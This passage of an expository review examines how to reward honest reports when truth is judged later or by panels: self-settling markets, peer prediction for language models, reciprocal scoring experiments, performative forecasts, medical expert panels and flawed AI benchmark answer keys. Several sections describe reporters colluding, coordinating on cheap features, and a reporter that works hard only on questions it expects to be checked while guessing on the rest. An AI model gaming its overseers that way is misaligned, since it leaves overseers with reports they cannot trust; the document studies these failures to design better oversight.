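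For the 80% test, 1 − δ is √(0.8 × 0.2) + √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.8, so δ and η are both 0.2. The bound becomes 0.9375 × 0.8ᵏ, which first falls below 0.01 at k = 21. The table compares this bound with exact results for a market that starts at 0.5. The second column gives the best report for someone with a belief of 0.80 when the judge never sees the report. The third shows how far someone with a belief of 0.20 could raise the expected verdict by claiming 0.80 to a judge who reads the report.

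| Tests the reporter cannot see | Best hidden report, belief 0.80 | Shift from claiming 0.80, belief 0.20 | Bound in Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.608 | 0.441 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.743 | 0.137 | 0.307 |
| 10 | 0.785 | 0.036 | 0.101 |
| 21 | 0.799 | 0.002 | 0.009 |

The bound is cautious, since 16 tests would be enough to keep the shift in the third column below 0.01. It also depends heavily on how accurate the tests are. If they were right only 60% of the time, the bound would require 149 tests.

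When the distortion is small, a lie can gain only a little. With a distortion of 0.01 and a market at 0.5, another formula from Srinivasan and colleagues limits the gain to 0.0145, while an honest move to 0.80 earns 0.19 on average. They prove that honest reporting is then an approximate equilibrium, meaning that nobody does noticeably better by departing from it while the others report honestly.

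The drawback is that the organiser must pay 21 people per question who have no accuracy bonus. To score about 100 reporters, the organiser would set α to 1/121, and each reporter would have a 16% chance of receiving the flat fee whatever they said. Running two separate markets and scoring each against the other would prevent reporters from influencing their judge, but neither market would combine all the evidence, and the reports would again lean towards the prior. The organiser could also pay people sooner by scoring each report against the one k places later. But if k is even and reporters know it, they can alternate between 0 and 1, so that each contradicts the previous report and agrees perfectly with the later one, which earns an unlimited payment. Scoring everyone against the same final report prevents this.

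The proof assumes that all reporters are rational, care only about their average payment, share a common prior and know all this about one another. Different evidence must lead to different beliefs, so that later reporters can work out what an earlier reporter saw from the probability they reported. No reporter's evidence can be nearly worthless or nearly conclusive. Later reporters must be honest, and their evidence must be independent once the truth of the claim is fixed.

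Experts of one school, or models trained on similar data, may well nearly share a prior. Independence is much less plausible for them, because they have learned from the same material and tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the 21 later tests are really one 80% test that everybody has copied, but the market treats them as independent. The final report will be close to 0 or 1, and a reporter whose own separate test came out positive sees a 0.68 probability that it will be close to 1. The best report is then 0.68 instead of 0.80, and adding more copies does not help.

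*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) studies a related scheme for language models, which rewards a model according to how much its answer helps other models predict a third model's answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen consider the need for a common prior the biggest barrier to practical use. They prove that honesty remains nearly optimal without one if the pool of models is large and diverse, with priors drawn independently from one population.

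The pool of models may have to be very large. Suppose there are four possible answers, one model's answer never changes the probability of another's by more than a factor of 2.7, and the models' priors differ by no more than that factor. To ensure with 95% confidence that a model can gain less than 0.1 by lying, the paper's formula requires nearly 1,500 models that answer and as many that predict, although fewer might be enough in practice. The result is about honesty, so it doesn't rule out a mistake that the whole population shares.

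### Agreement without effort

When the reporters also supply the verdict, they can agree without doing any work. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. All three win a prize if their answers match, and otherwise nobody does. It is an equilibrium for all three to give the same answer, whichever one it is, because anyone who switched alone would lose the prize.

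Karger and colleagues then suppose that Anna always does the work, that Bob and Charlie know one of the group does, and that everyone who does the work expects the others who do it to reach the same answer. They conclude that 500 million is now the only equilibrium. With this prize, however, one diligent person does not rule out other equilibria. If Bob and Charlie both answer 0, nobody wins, but neither could win by switching alone, so they have no reason to do the work. For practical use, they propose two teams, with each forecaster paid for being close to the other team's median, but one diligent member cannot move the median of an otherwise lazy team either.

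The remedy works much better if the organiser scores everyone against people known to be diligent. This is the main idea of reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of a group with a strong record. Building such a record requires many questions that have outcomes, and the method relies on good forecasting on those questions carrying over to the ones that don't.

A forecaster may also know something that the other group does not. To address this, Karger and colleagues propose large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But people who search in the same places do not have independent chances, and whoever finds the article must still persuade enough teammates to move the median. Friends on opposite teams could also agree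 on their answers in advance. The organiser can make this harder by keeping team membership anonymous and adding more teams.

Srinivasan and colleagues' market discourages lazy reporting but doesn't rule it out. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous report, so everyone after the first scored reporter earns zero. Honest reporters expect to earn more than that, but the extra earnings have to make up for their effort. Lazy equilibria do occur in practice, since one of the experiments that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) review in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* found participants colluding on uninformative answers, though three others found truthful reporting.

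### Coordinating on cheap features

Reporters can also vary their answers and still avoid the work. Gao and colleagues' main example is students who grade one another's essays. Judging quality takes time, but anyone can see an essay's length and formatting at a glance. If all the graders give high marks to long essays, their marks vary from essay to essay and agree closely, as they would if everyone graded carefully.

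Some payment rules are designed to make honesty the most profitable equilibrium by reducing the reward for agreement that is common across many items. Gao and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee this if it uses only the reports, without prior information about what patterns to expect. Suppose length and quality have exactly the same statistical pattern, both in how they vary across essays and in how graders agree about them. The rule then pays the same for reporting either one, but judging length saves the effort of reading, so every grader is better off in the equilibrium where they all report length.

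The self-settling market has a similar weakness. If every reporter instead answered whether most people would find the claim plausible, the payments would work just as well for that question. Reporters who repeat one number are paid zero, but that wouldn't apply here, because these reporters would be adding real information about plausibility. Srinivasan and colleagues discuss a simpler case, in which everyone swaps yes and no, and consider it exceedingly unlikely. Strangers would have trouble coordinating on such a swap, but they could all answer about plausibility without coordinating, because it is an obvious feature of the claim.

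### What occasional checks buy

Gao and colleagues' remedy is to check a random sample of the reports against trusted evaluations, such as grades from teaching assistants. They compare a flat payment with peer prediction as ways to pay for the unchecked reports.

With a flat payment, each grader chooses between reading carefully and going by length. Suppose the grades are pass or fail, and a checked grader earns $10 for matching the teaching assistant. Careful graders match 80% of the time and those who go by length match 50%, so careful reading earns an average of $3 more when there is a check. If the effort of careful reading costs the grader the equivalent of 30 cents, checking 10% of the reports is enough. In general, the minimum checking rate is the cost of careful reading divided by the extra amount it earns in a check.

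Now suppose the unchecked reports earn $1 for agreeing with another grader. If everyone goes by length, they always agree. A single grader who started to read carefully would agree with the others only half the time, and so would lose an average of 50 cents on each unchecked report. The organiser would need to check 23% of the reports to make the switch worthwhile. Checking 19% would be enough to make careful grading by everyone pay better than everyone going by length, but each grader would still have to trust the others to be careful. Gao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, none of the peer prediction rules of this kind known to them needs fewer checks than a flat payment. An earlier study by the same group found that flat payments with occasional checks worked well over three years of a large class.

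These numbers leave out the cost of payments, which is reasonable when the rewards are marks or points. Doubling the reward in a check halves the number of checks needed, so an organiser who pays real money has to weigh the cost of rewards against the cost of checks. The trusted evaluations also have to be right on average. If the teaching assistants prefer long essays too, the checks will reward graders for going by length.

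If a reporter can tell which questions will have outcomes, it can work hard on those and guess on the rest, so checking its temperature forecasts gives it no reason to think carefully about the Othello question. A trusted panel that examines a random sample in depth can cover both kinds of question, but its decisions are also verdicts. The self-settling market can use trusted people too, as its last k reporters. This gives everyone before them a reason to be honest, but in the example it would take 21 trusted people for each question.

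### Reports that change what they predict

A published report can also change the verdict by changing the world. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call a forecast correct if it matches the probabilities that hold after its publication. Sometimes no such forecast exists. In one of their examples, policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half, and distancing always prevents the cases. A forecast above one half then leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many, so no forecast is correct.

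Even when a correct forecast exists, an ordinary proper scoring rule may not reward it. Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability r that a panel will judge a research programme a success. Funders react to the forecast, so the panel votes yes with probability 0.2 + 0.6r. The only correct forecast is 0.5. Its expected loss under the Brier score is 0.25, while forecasts of 0 and 1 each have an expected loss of 0.20. The forecaster therefore does best by publishing 0 or 1, because either makes the vote more predictable.

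The organiser could keep the forecast secret until the vote, but nobody could use it before then, and the panel would lose any evidence it contains.

Boeken and colleagues suggest asking for conditional forecasts instead, such as how the panel will vote if funding continues and how it will vote if funding stops. If the forecast affects the vote only through funding, a correct pair of answers always exists. But the forecaster can still influence which condition occurs. Suppose the panel is equally likely to vote yes or no with funding, and certain to vote no without it. A forecaster who falsely claims that the panel would vote no even with funding may persuade the funders to stop. The false claim is then never tested, and the forecast of a no vote without funding scores perfectly. The funders could make some funding decisions at random to prevent this, but they would sometimes make the worse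 choice. They could also tie part of the forecaster's pay to how well things turn out for them, but they would need a way to measure that.

They also propose scoring an unbiased estimate of the squared distance between the forecast and the probabilities it brings about. For yes-or-no verdicts, this takes two panels that vote independently after reading the same forecast r. The product of the differences between the forecast and their votes, (r − v₁)(r − v₂), averages to the squared distance between the forecast and the true chance of a yes. In the funding example, the expected loss is zero at 0.5 and 0.04 at either extreme, so the correct forecast is now the best one. The organiser has to pay for two panels, and any mistakes they share restore part of the reward for predictability. The score also cannot help if the panels vote yes with whatever probability the forecaster publishes, because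 every forecast is then correct and a careful one scores no better than a guess.

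## Experiments with forecasters scored against better forecasters

Two studies of reciprocal scoring provide the main evidence on whether people report their own beliefs when paid to predict a judge. Karger and colleagues ran the first on questions that had outcomes, so they could check the answers. The second was about policies whose effects nobody would ever observe.

### A randomised test on questions with outcomes

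In early June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,479 users of the survey platform Prolific ten questions about 30 June. The questions covered COVID-19 cases, deaths and vaccinations, the price of oil, an American stock index, the temperature in New York and Sydney, and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each question, participants gave the five numbers they thought the answer had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. The researchers had registered their design and analysis in advance. They excluded 195 people who had failed attention checks, finished too quickly or given impossible answers, which left 1,284.

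Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. The Brier group competed for five prizes of $100, which went to the forecasts closest to the outcomes. The reciprocal group competed for the same prizes, but these went to the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, people who had ranked in roughly the top 2% in earlier forecasting tournaments. The control group knew that accuracy would not affect their pay, and five of them won $100 in a lottery. Another 17 people, all superforecasters, answered under the Brier group's rules.

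The main measure of error was the squared distance between a person's middle estimate and the outcome, expressed in standard deviations of the control group. Lower scores are better, and zero is the control group's average, which is well above the group's median because a few forecasters did very badly.

| Group | People | Median error, middle number | Median error, all five numbers | Median minutes spent |
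|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, both scored groups beat the control group, and the difference between the two scored groups was not significant (p = 0.40). These two groups also spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources. Judging by the medians, reciprocal scoring produced nearly as much improvement as Brier scoring.

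But this estimate is imprecise. If we compare averages instead of medians, the improvement over the control group was 0.18 with Brier scoring and 0.12 with reciprocal scoring. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.07 to 0.19, so reciprocal scoring may have worked as well as Brier scoring or may not have improved on the control group at all.

On the measure that used all five numbers, the reciprocal group did significantly worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03). This measure adds up the squared distance of each number from the outcome, so it penalises forecasters for admitting uncertainty. If a forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve, giving the five numbers that correctly describe it leads to more than twice the expected error of giving the middle number five times. The reciprocal group's typical range was wider than the Brier group's on eight of the ten questions and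 the same on the other two. Its worse result may therefore come from wider ranges rather than worse knowledge.

### Why this judge was easy to be honest with

Lehmann objects that the study did not test reciprocal scoring as its inventors propose it, with two comparable groups predicting each other. Prolific users instead predicted the answers of much better forecasters. If the users assumed that the superforecasters' answers would be close to the truth, they had a stronger reason to be honest than if they had been predicting their equals. He adds that skilled forecasters may respond differently and may be better at colluding.

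The instructions encouraged this assumption by describing superforecasters as unusually good at avoiding biases and saying that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. The participants also could not predict where the panel would differ from them. The median superforecaster expected about 75,000 new COVID-19 cases in India on 30 June. The median in the reciprocal group was about 122,000, slightly further away than the control group's 117,000. People who know so little about their judge can usually predict its answer best by estimating the truth themselves.

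The superforecasters were also competing for accuracy prizes, so outcomes still influenced the standard the reciprocal group had to meet. A panel could not have this incentive on a question that never gets an outcome.

The comparison with the control group has a separate problem, because it cannot distinguish the effect of the scoring rule from the effect of telling people that accuracy pays. Karger and colleagues did explain their scoring rule, but they also told both scored groups that accuracy would pay, while they told the control group to give their opinions naturally, as if talking with friends. Such statements can have a large effect on their own. Lehmann describes an experiment in which Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people how much of their earnings they would donate. When the question was hypothetical, people said 77% on average, but those who actually had to pay gave 44%. A third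 group, also answering hypothetically, read that truthful answers would earn them more, and averaged 47%.

Lehmann reviews several other experiments that tested related rules. Atanasov and colleagues (2025) studied judgements about unlikely events and found that proxy scoring improved accuracy over unrewarded answers by about as much as the Brier score did. This agrees with the Prolific study. Court and colleagues (2018) paid people for coming close to the median forecast of a film's box-office revenue. These forecasts were better than random guesses but much less accurate than the same people's forecasts on other questions, which were scored against outcomes. The two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty, so the scoring rule may not explain the gap.

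Mandal and colleagues (2020) compared crowdworkers' answers with average forecasts from a tournament, a design similar to the Prolific one. But every group did worse than random guessing, so we can learn little about the reward from the experiment.

People behaved differently when they had to predict their peers. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014), crowdworkers played a simple peer prediction game over many rounds and could see what each combination of answers would pay. They soon coordinated on false answers that paid more than the truth, while a group on fixed pay was more honest. The game made coordination unusually easy, and honesty took no effort, which favoured fixed pay. But the experiment tested mutual prediction, which the Prolific study did not.

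### Thirteen policies that nobody could test

For their second study, in the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records. The forecasters estimated how many people in the United States would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and in 2021. They then considered eleven policies and two bundles of policies, and estimated how many people would die if the government immediately adopted each one. For 2021, they did this for only five of the thirteen options.

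Governments are more likely to order people to wear masks when an epidemic is severe, so a forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still expect more deaths in a future with a mask mandate than in one without. The question specified immediate adoption so that, with everything else unchanged, the difference from the baseline forecast would be an estimate of the effect of the mandate itself.

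The teams worked separately for two weeks, and for the first four days forecasters could not see their own teammates' forecasts either. Each forecaster's bonus shrank with the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median.

The two teams ranked the policies similarly. For deaths prevented in 2020, the correlation between their rankings was 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. At the 25th and 75th percentiles it was 0.60 and 0.74. The forecasters expected the most from a bundle of a three-week stay-at-home order, a mask mandate and free masks. Their median estimate was that it would prevent 48,000 deaths in 2020, less than the total of 64,750 for its three parts estimated separately. They expected a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to prevent no deaths that year.

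Some of this agreement is unsurprising. A bundle of policies should prevent at least as many deaths as any one of them alone, unless one does harm, so a consistent team will rank the bundle higher. The teams also had access to the same published research, and Karger and colleagues had deliberately chosen policies that researchers had already studied in detail.

Karger and colleagues later compared the forecasters' ranking with studies of the effects of such policies. A study of 114 areas in Europe by Sharma and colleagues (2021), whose authors include Monrad, found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities. The forecasters had reached similar conclusions. Other analyses found only weak evidence that contact tracing reduced deaths, and the forecasters had ranked it fourth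 from the bottom. But they ranked the stay-at-home order first among the single policies, while several studies found little evidence that such orders worked. Karger and colleagues suggest that their hypothetical order was stricter than most real ones.

The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15*, on Astral Codex Ten, compared the ranking with another well-known study, by Brauner and colleagues, and found the ranking broadly reasonable. It explains the disagreement about stay-at-home orders differently. The scientists estimated what an order adds once specific restrictions are in place, while the forecasters seem to have included the effect of those restrictions. The post also warns that a match would not be impressive, because forecasters could have found the best paper and copied its results. Copying good research is a sensible way to answer, but then the match is not independent evidence that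 the ranking is right.

The two baseline questions eventually got outcomes, and the forecasts were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and the median forecaster gave only a 5% chance to more than 300,000, but the country passed 300,000 before the end of September. The ranking of policies might still be right if the forecasters underestimated the whole epidemic, but their estimates of lives saved would then probably be too low.

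Nobody's bonus depended on these outcomes. If the other team's median was also near 280,000, a forecaster who correctly expected 379,000 deaths in 2020 would have earned more by reporting the lower number.

### What the forecasters said they did

Karger and colleagues had foreseen four ways the method might fail. One was that forecasters might expect the other team to be biased, for example too optimistic about pandemics, and adjust their own reports to match. They proposed admitting only people with strong records. Superforecasters have been well calibrated on many kinds of question, so adjusting for an expected bias in their forecasts should not improve a forecaster's score.

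Forecasters might also leave out information that they expect the other team to miss. Large teams are meant to prevent this, but the teams in the second study were small. If each member had a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, a team of 12 would miss it 28% of the time.

They suggest discouraging laziness by choosing people who care about their reputation among teammates, requiring everyone to contribute visibly to the discussion, and having outside judges rate forecasters' reasons. Besides keeping teams anonymous, organisers can discourage collusion by monitoring how forecasters reason and scoring each one against randomly chosen members of other teams.

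After the tournament, 19 of the 21 participants completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven said they had sometimes reported something else. Those seven estimated the difference between their reports and their beliefs at 15% on average.

The most common reason, which seven people gave, was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. The forecasting platform displayed this median, so following it took no effort. Five people thought they could see patterns in how forecasters would answer. Four suspected the other team of a bias, and three thought they had information the other team lacked.

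These numbers are small and depend on what people were willing to admit. Still, some forecasters with excellent records noticed the difference between predicting deaths and predicting their team's forecasts, and some acted on it. Moving towards the team's median may even have made an individual forecast more accurate, since the median is usually more accurate than the individual forecasts behind it. But the median contains less independent information when forecasters have copied one another.

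### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposed using reciprocal scoring for questions about the distant future. When asking a question that will take decades to settle, organisers would also ask each forecaster to predict the other team's median answer, which can be scored within days. The paper hypothesises, without data, that forecasts scored this way will lose accuracy more slowly as questions reach further ahead, because people take more care when they expect feedback soon. It also notes that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions.

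The Forecasting Research Institute used a version of this idea in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, most of the money rewarded things like persuading other participants, predicting intermediate events and guessing what others would guess, rather than forecasting extinction itself. The institute's announcement of the results, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, describes persuasive arguments and accurate predictions of other participants' views as possible early signs of a reliable long-range forecaster.

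The median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Participants who were better at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities for every source of catastrophe and extinction. If this skill indicates accuracy, the result is a reason to trust the lower estimates.

The result has another possible explanation. People often assume that others think as they do, and people with typical views predict others well by doing so. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. These participants would have scored badly at predicting others whether or not they were right about AI.

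By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual did not beat a rule that assumed no change. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about extinction.

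The summary does not report whether the participants who were best at predicting others were also more accurate on the 38 questions. Its other results do not settle this, because two measures can both be related to a third without being related to each other. Some evidence of a connection comes from outside the tournament. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* rates forecasters by how similar their forecasts are to those of their peers, and reports that this identifies talented forecasters before any event has an outcome, though the method can work only where the crowd is roughly right.

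The superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would achieve gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and specialists gave 24.6%.

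### When reporters know the judge's mistake

The Olympiad question shows what could have happened if superforecasters had served as the judge. With their 2.3% as the verdict, a reporter who gave the gold medal a 50% chance in 2022 would have lost 0.23 under the Brier formula, and one who matched the panel would have lost nothing. Scored against the outcome, the reporter who said 50% would have lost 0.25, and the one who matched the panel would have lost 0.95. With superforecasters as the judge, a reporter who had noticed that they tend to underestimate AI progress could have improved their score by underestimating it too.

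A model that Karger and colleagues use to justify reciprocal scoring can show how strong this pressure is. In the model, forecasters care about the truth to some degree α and earn a prize of size π for being close to the other forecasters' average. Let x be the forecaster's best estimate and b the amount by which she expects the others to differ from it. Her best report is then

report = x + b × π / (α + π)

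Under the model's assumption that everyone's information is right on average, b is zero and the best report is x. But suppose a forecaster in the COVID-19 study expects 350,000 deaths and thinks the other team will say 280,000. If the truth and the prize matter equally to her, she reports 315,000. If the organiser triples the prize, she reports 297,500. A larger prize encourages people to work harder, but it also gives them more reason to repeat an error they expect from the judge.

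Neither study by Karger and colleagues measures how people respond to this pressure. The Prolific users had no way of knowing where the superforecasters would go wrong. Some members of the COVID-19 teams thought they knew where the other team would go wrong, but there was no comparison group paid for accuracy, so nobody can tell how much their adjustments changed the forecasts. A direct test would give reporters reliable evidence, such as the record on AI benchmarks, of a mistake the judges share. It would then randomly assign some reporters to be paid according to outcomes and others according to the judges' forecasts. The difference between the two groups' reports would show how far people follow a judge they know is wrong.

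## Expert panels as the record of what was true

Doctors, betting markets and the makers of AI tests already treat the verdicts of experts or voters as the truth. Their record shows how often such judges are wrong, and whether a reporter could have predicted their mistakes.

### A council for questions about AI

The AI Forecasting Resolution Council, whose founders devised the Othello example, began in 2019 as a service open to any forecasting project. The founders wanted at least five AI researchers, and possibly twenty or more later, from different organisations and fields. Members would publicly promise to answer by a set date. They would meet about once a quarter and decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote, without having to give reasons. Projects applied through a form, and the council promised to tell them within a week whether it could take the question.

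The plan allowed each member about one hour to look over a batch of questions and two hours to settle all of them. That is little time for a question like the Othello one, so members would probably have relied heavily on what they already believed. A forecaster who had read their papers might have predicted many of their votes.

The founders said they could choose at random who voted on each question. Suppose that 12 of 20 members distrust any inference from one board game to another. If all 20 vote, the sceptics will win. If the organiser draws five, the sceptics win only 70% of the time, so the verdict is harder to predict. But if 18 of the 20 are sceptics, any five will have a sceptical majority. Random choice makes it harder to predict a verdict from the quirks of individual members, but not from a view that nearly everyone in the field shares.

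The founders also required that, for questions about how good or plausible something is, forecasting the underlying event should generally take less effort than forecasting the evaluators' opinions. The theory of scoring rules mostly leaves out effort. But forecasters will read the members' old blog posts instead of studying the subject if an afternoon of reading improves a forecast as much as a month of study. Two other parts of the plan made this problem worse. The members' names would be public, and the council would publish its verdicts as a guide to later cases. Both are good for accountability and consistency, but they also help forecasters study the judge.

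Some questions written for such a council had a further problem. One asked whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. The answer would be yes if someone reported such a score, or if a council thought it 95% likely that a competent laboratory could build such a system. Suppose a forecaster expects that nobody will build one and that the council will settle on 90%. The forecaster and the council both think the system is very probably feasible, but the forecaster should report a probability near zero because 90% falls short of the threshold.

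The council does not seem to have lasted. *Long list of AI questions*, from about 2023, asks many of its questions in terms of what a "resolution council" would estimate, but treats the council as something users would first have to find. A panel would suit some of these questions well, such as how much the Chinese government spends on training AI models. The government probably won't disclose the figure, but experts in 2040 may be able to estimate it from evidence that nobody has now. The list expresses more doubt about asking a council how much extinction risk a training run many times larger than GPT-4's would pose, since the council would not necessarily know more than the forecasters.

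### Diagnosis without a definitive test

Medicine has much more experience with panels. Researchers measuring a new test's accuracy must first establish which patients are ill, but no single test for heart failure or dementia is free of error. In a 2009 review, Reitsma and colleagues discussed fixed rules for combining several tests, statistical models that infer the disease from the pattern of results, and panels of experts who read each patient's file and agree on a diagnosis. Researchers can also check whether the new test predicts what happens to patients later.

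In *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) examined 81 studies that used panels. The panels were small. Of the 63 studies that gave a number, 29 used two experts and 18 used three, and no panel had more than nine. Nearly all the panels worked from written summaries, and only nine studies also showed them original material such as X-ray images. Group decisions were about three times as common as tallies of individual opinions.

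Only 14 of the 81 studies described their panels completely enough for someone else to repeat the procedure. 29 explained what happened when the experts disagreed, and reporting had not improved over time. A rule for handling disagreements can bias the verdict. For example, one cardiovascular study with a panel of four counted the disease as absent whenever the panel could not agree. A reporter predicting such a panel's verdicts would score best by lowering the probability it reports for every patient with confusing symptoms, however likely the disease was.

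In *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections*, three physicians labelled each patient without seeing one another's labels or the result of the blood test under study, and two matching labels settled the diagnosis. The labels partly reflected treatment as well as infection. Patients with both bacteria and a virus were labelled "bacterial" because doctors treat them much like patients with only a bacterial infection. The study *BV score differentiates viral from bacterial-viral co-infection in adenovirus PCR positive children* used two or three paediatricians in much the same way and recorded "indeterminate" when there was no majority. This is more honest than forcing a diagnosis, but if researchers then leave out the indeterminate patients, they measure the test's accuracy on the easier cases.

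Only 17 of the 81 studies reported how far their panels agreed. Ten of them compared the opinions of individual members, and seven looked at the decisions of the whole group. Bertens and colleagues do not average these figures, and an average would be hard to interpret. The usual statistic, kappa, measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. If two doctors agree on 90% of patients and each diagnoses the disease in half of them, kappa is 0.80. If they still agree on 90% but each diagnoses the disease in only a tenth, kappa is 0.44, because two doctors who nearly always say "healthy" will often agree by chance.

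Agreement among experts is also weak evidence of truth when they trained in the same way. Ten studies compared the panel's diagnosis with some other method, and four of these used clinical follow-up, meaning what happened to the patient afterwards. Follow-up is the medical version of a judge who decides later, since an illness that was doubtful in March may be obvious by September. Follow-up information was given to the panels in 21 studies. But doctors order more tests for patients who already look ill, and some patients never come back, so the later evidence is best for patients whom someone already suspected of being ill.

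In the approach psychiatric researchers call "longitudinal expert all data", experts diagnose a patient from everything learned over time. *The LEADING guideline* sets reporting standards for this method and other expert panels, drawing on earlier reviews of how researchers had used them.

### Letting the panel see the test

A panel that knows the result of the test under study may give it too much weight. The researchers then compare the test with an answer that its own result influenced, so the test looks more accurate than it is. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias. Hiding the result leaves the panel with less evidence, so it makes more mistakes. Bertens and colleagues describe both risks but do not estimate their size, which depends on the test and the panel.

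A made-up example shows how the two risks compare. Half of the patients have a disease, and a new test is right 70% of the time for ill and healthy patients alike. The panel's other evidence gives the correct diagnosis for 80% of patients and no information about the rest. In those unclear cases, the panel guesses at random if it cannot see the new test's result and adopts that result if it can.

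| What the panel sees | Panel's verdict is right | Test agrees with the panel | Test's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the new test | 90% | 66% | 70% |
| Everything, including the new test | 94% | 76% | 70% |

The panel that sees the test result gets more diagnoses right, 94% against 90%, which is plainly better for a doctor choosing a treatment. But it gives a worse estimate of how good the test is. The first panel, which doesn't see the result, comes closer, although it makes the test look slightly worse than it is.

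In deferred evaluation, the reporter's answer plays the role of the new test. A judge who reads the answer may be right more often but still overrate the reporter, especially on hard questions, where the judge has little other evidence.

Of the 53 studies that reported whether they had withheld anything from the panel, 23 withheld the results of the test under study and 21 showed the panel everything. Two studies had the panel decide twice, first without the test results and then with them. In the example, this would show that the test changed the diagnosis for 10% of patients, all of them unclear cases. The researchers could use the first verdict to estimate the test's accuracy and the second to treat the patient. Similarly, an organiser could score a forecast against the verdict the panel gave before reading it, and publish the verdict the panel gave afterwards. But the first verdict would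 leave out any information that only the forecaster had, as happens whenever a report is hidden from the panel.

### Errors in expert answer keys

Experts write difficult questions for AI benchmarks, along with the answers used to grade AI systems. Later audits can show how often the experts were wrong.

In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. An error doesn't necessarily make a problem's answer wrong, because it may be in the wording. Experts in mathematics can usually agree on whether an argument works once someone has pointed out the flaw, but panels that judge grants or counterfactuals have no comparable way to discover their mistakes.

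Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse audited its text-only chemistry and biology questions. An AI search tool compared the answers with the scientific literature, and human experts reviewed a sample. FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an element of which physicists have made only a few atoms. The auditors objected that oganesson would probably be a solid and that nobody counts it as part of the Earth's matter.

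The benchmark's creators replied with their own review, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health. The two reviews covered somewhat different questions and used different standards, so neither figure refutes the other. Both are high for answers written by specialists and reviewed by other specialists. The oganesson question shows that part of the argument is about what words such as "gas" should cover, which further research will not settle.

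The way people collected the questions probably raised the error rate. Humanity's Last Exam accepted questions only if leading AI models failed to give the official answer, and a question with a wrong official answer easily passes that filter. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong answers, and the models solve 80% of the sound questions but never match a wrong answer. Of every 100 submissions, 19 sound questions and 5 faulty ones pass, so 21% of the final set is faulty. A panel that hears only disputed cases could have a similar problem. In 16 of the medical studies, the full panel mainly saw patients its members had found hard to diagnose individually, and its accuracy on ordinary patients would be a poor guide to its accuracy on those.

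More careful checking is possible. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *ENGTRACE*, built an engineering benchmark from 150 templates, each of which generates many versions of a problem with its worked solution. In each of five branches of engineering, three experts reviewed 30 templates mixed with four that the researchers had deliberately spoiled. The experts did not know which templates were spoiled, and they solved one version of each problem by hand before seeing the official solution.

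The experts rejected the spoiled templates in all 60 readings. Their own solutions matched the official ones within 1% in 459 of 504 comparable cases, or 91%. They also caught faults that an earlier screening by AI models had missed. In the first round, a majority of the experts rejected 15 of the 147 templates that had passed that screening. All 150 templates won unanimous approval only after six rounds of review.

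The planted faults are the most useful part of this design, because they test the judges on cases where the organiser knows the answer. Even so, judges who caught all 60 could still have a true miss rate of about one in twenty, and a planted fault may be easier to notice than one an expert makes by accident. Solving the problem first also helps, because reviewers tend to find a worked solution convincing once they have read it. But this only works when an expert can solve the problem independently and check the result against a key, which nobody can do for a question such as what a tax reform would have done.

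### Judges who know how things turned out

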